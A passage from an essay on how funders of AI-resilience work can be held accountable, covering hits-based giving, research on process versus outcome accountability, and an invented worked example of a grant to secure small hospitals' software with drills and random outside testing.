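In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, made a broader version of this argument under the name "hits-based giving". It compared philanthropy to investing in start-ups, where most fail and a few enormous successes make up for the losses. One of its examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poorer countries. It argued that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence in advance or expect to justify every decision fully in writing.

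If a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, and nine achieve nothing while the tenth produces $100 million of benefit, the portfolio has returned $10 for every dollar. A rule that cancelled grants without early results might have cancelled the tenth. The historical examples are weaker evidence than this arithmetic, because people remember successes like the Green Revolution and forget the long shots that failed.

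Resilience also differs from crop research because its successes may never be visible. A pandemic prevented by cleaner air can't be observed the way rising harvests could. A funder can't be held to account if it defends every failure as a long shot and can't name any event that would count as a success.

Hits-based giving can be partly checked if the funder makes many grants, says beforehand what would count as a hit, and publishes how likely it thinks each hit is. For research on disinfecting air, a hit might be a lamp that is safe, effective, and cheap enough for schools to buy. A funder that makes 50 such grants and gives each a 10 percent chance should expect about five hits. If its estimates were right and the grants were independent, the chance of no hits would be about 0.5 percent, so a complete failure would be strong evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. With only ten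 grants, the chance would be about 35 percent, and a complete failure would show very little.

### Judging the decision or the result

An overseer can hold a funder accountable for its decision process or for its results. To judge the process, the overseer checks whether the funder looked for evidence, listened to critics and asked what would happen without the grant. Results include whether a hospital the funder supported kept running.

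When results depend mostly on luck, as they do with rare disasters, voters or boards who judge by results will often reward the wrong people. Judging by process avoids this, but people can follow every step of a procedure without thinking. The officials who approved Michigan's sno-cone machines, for example, may not have broken any rules.

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed laboratory research on how the two kinds of accountability affect judgement. People who expected to explain how they reached a decision tended to weigh the evidence more even-handedly. Those who expected to be judged only on the outcome were more likely to stick with a choice that was going badly, perhaps because abandoning it would mean admitting a mistake. A funder judged only on outcomes could have the same reason to keep a failing programme going.

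A later experiment, reported in 2017 by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues, complicates this. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge with others.

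The difference may come down to feedback. Forecasters in a tournament regularly learn whether they were right and can adjust. A hospital that runs a drill every year gets similar feedback, and it makes sense to judge its security programme mainly by results. A funder of defences against engineered pandemics may never find out whether it chose well, so an overseer has little to judge except the reasoning. Neither study involved grant-makers, so this is an extrapolation.

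For a resilience budget, this suggests judging the tested grants by their results and the capped share by its reasoning. Published predictions help with both because they record the reasoning and can later prove wrong.

### A grant for small hospitals, step by step

Suppose a foundation wants to spend $20 million over three years securing the software of 200 small hospitals. The figures that follow are invented to show what the rules would involve.

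The foundation starts with the inclusion test. The hospitals' patients are at risk if the computers fail, AI makes attacks on those computers easier, and the money would directly help the hospitals cope, so the grant counts as AI resilience. The foundation then asks each hospital for two years of security budgets. The budgets show that $3 million of the proposed spending would go on software licences the hospitals already buy. The foundation removes the licences from the plan, puts the $3 million towards new work, and requires the hospitals to keep paying for the licences.

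Next, it names the function, which is emergency care with the network switched off. The hospitals run the drill with actors so that real patients don't have to wait. In the drill, staff process 45 percent as many patients as normal, and the target is 75 percent within three years. The foundation also records that 70 percent of the hospitals are still exposed to a serious flaw a week after a fix comes out, and sets a target of 20 percent.

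Tracking both the fixes and the drill reduces the bonus problem. If the foundation tracked only the fixes, the charity running the programme would have little reason to help nurses practise on paper. The drill also keeps the programme broad, because it does not depend on what cut off the network.

The foundation pays $8 million at the start so the charity can hire people. It pays $6 million when the charity publishes the baseline, and the last $6 million when it publishes the final results, good or bad.

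Outside testers visit 40 of the 200 hospitals, chosen at random, at the beginning and the end. At $15,000 a visit, this costs $1.2 million. The sample has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, so it can detect a fall in exposure to flaws from 70 percent to 20 percent, but not one from 70 percent to 65 percent.

The charity can spend up to 15 percent of the money, or $3 million, on work that neither measure would capture. It might build a network of hospital technicians who trust each other enough to call for help early. The charity assigns this work to a separate team on a flat budget, and the foundation publishes its reasons for thinking the network is worth having.

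Suppose each hospital spends 50 hours on budgets and drills at $60 an hour, for a total of $600,000 across all hospitals, and the foundation spends $200,000 on checking. With the $1.2 million for testers, the rules would cost $2 million, or 10 percent of the grant. The remaining $18 million would have to do about 11 percent more good per dollar to make up for that.

In this example, the budget check alone would cover the cost of the rules. Without any rules, $3 million would have gone on licences the hospitals were already buying, leaving $17 million for new work. With the rules, $18 million is left. If the hospitals had not been planning to replace their own spending with the new funds, the rules would have to pay for themselves another way, for example by helping the hospitals find in the first round of drills that most of the trouble came from something cheap to fix, such as missing paper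 forms.

Hospitals could still learn to pass the drill without becoming more resilient. If every drill switches off the network on a weekday morning, they will prepare for that case. Testers can vary the day and what they switch off, without announcing either in advance. This makes the drills slightly more expensive but much closer to a real failure.
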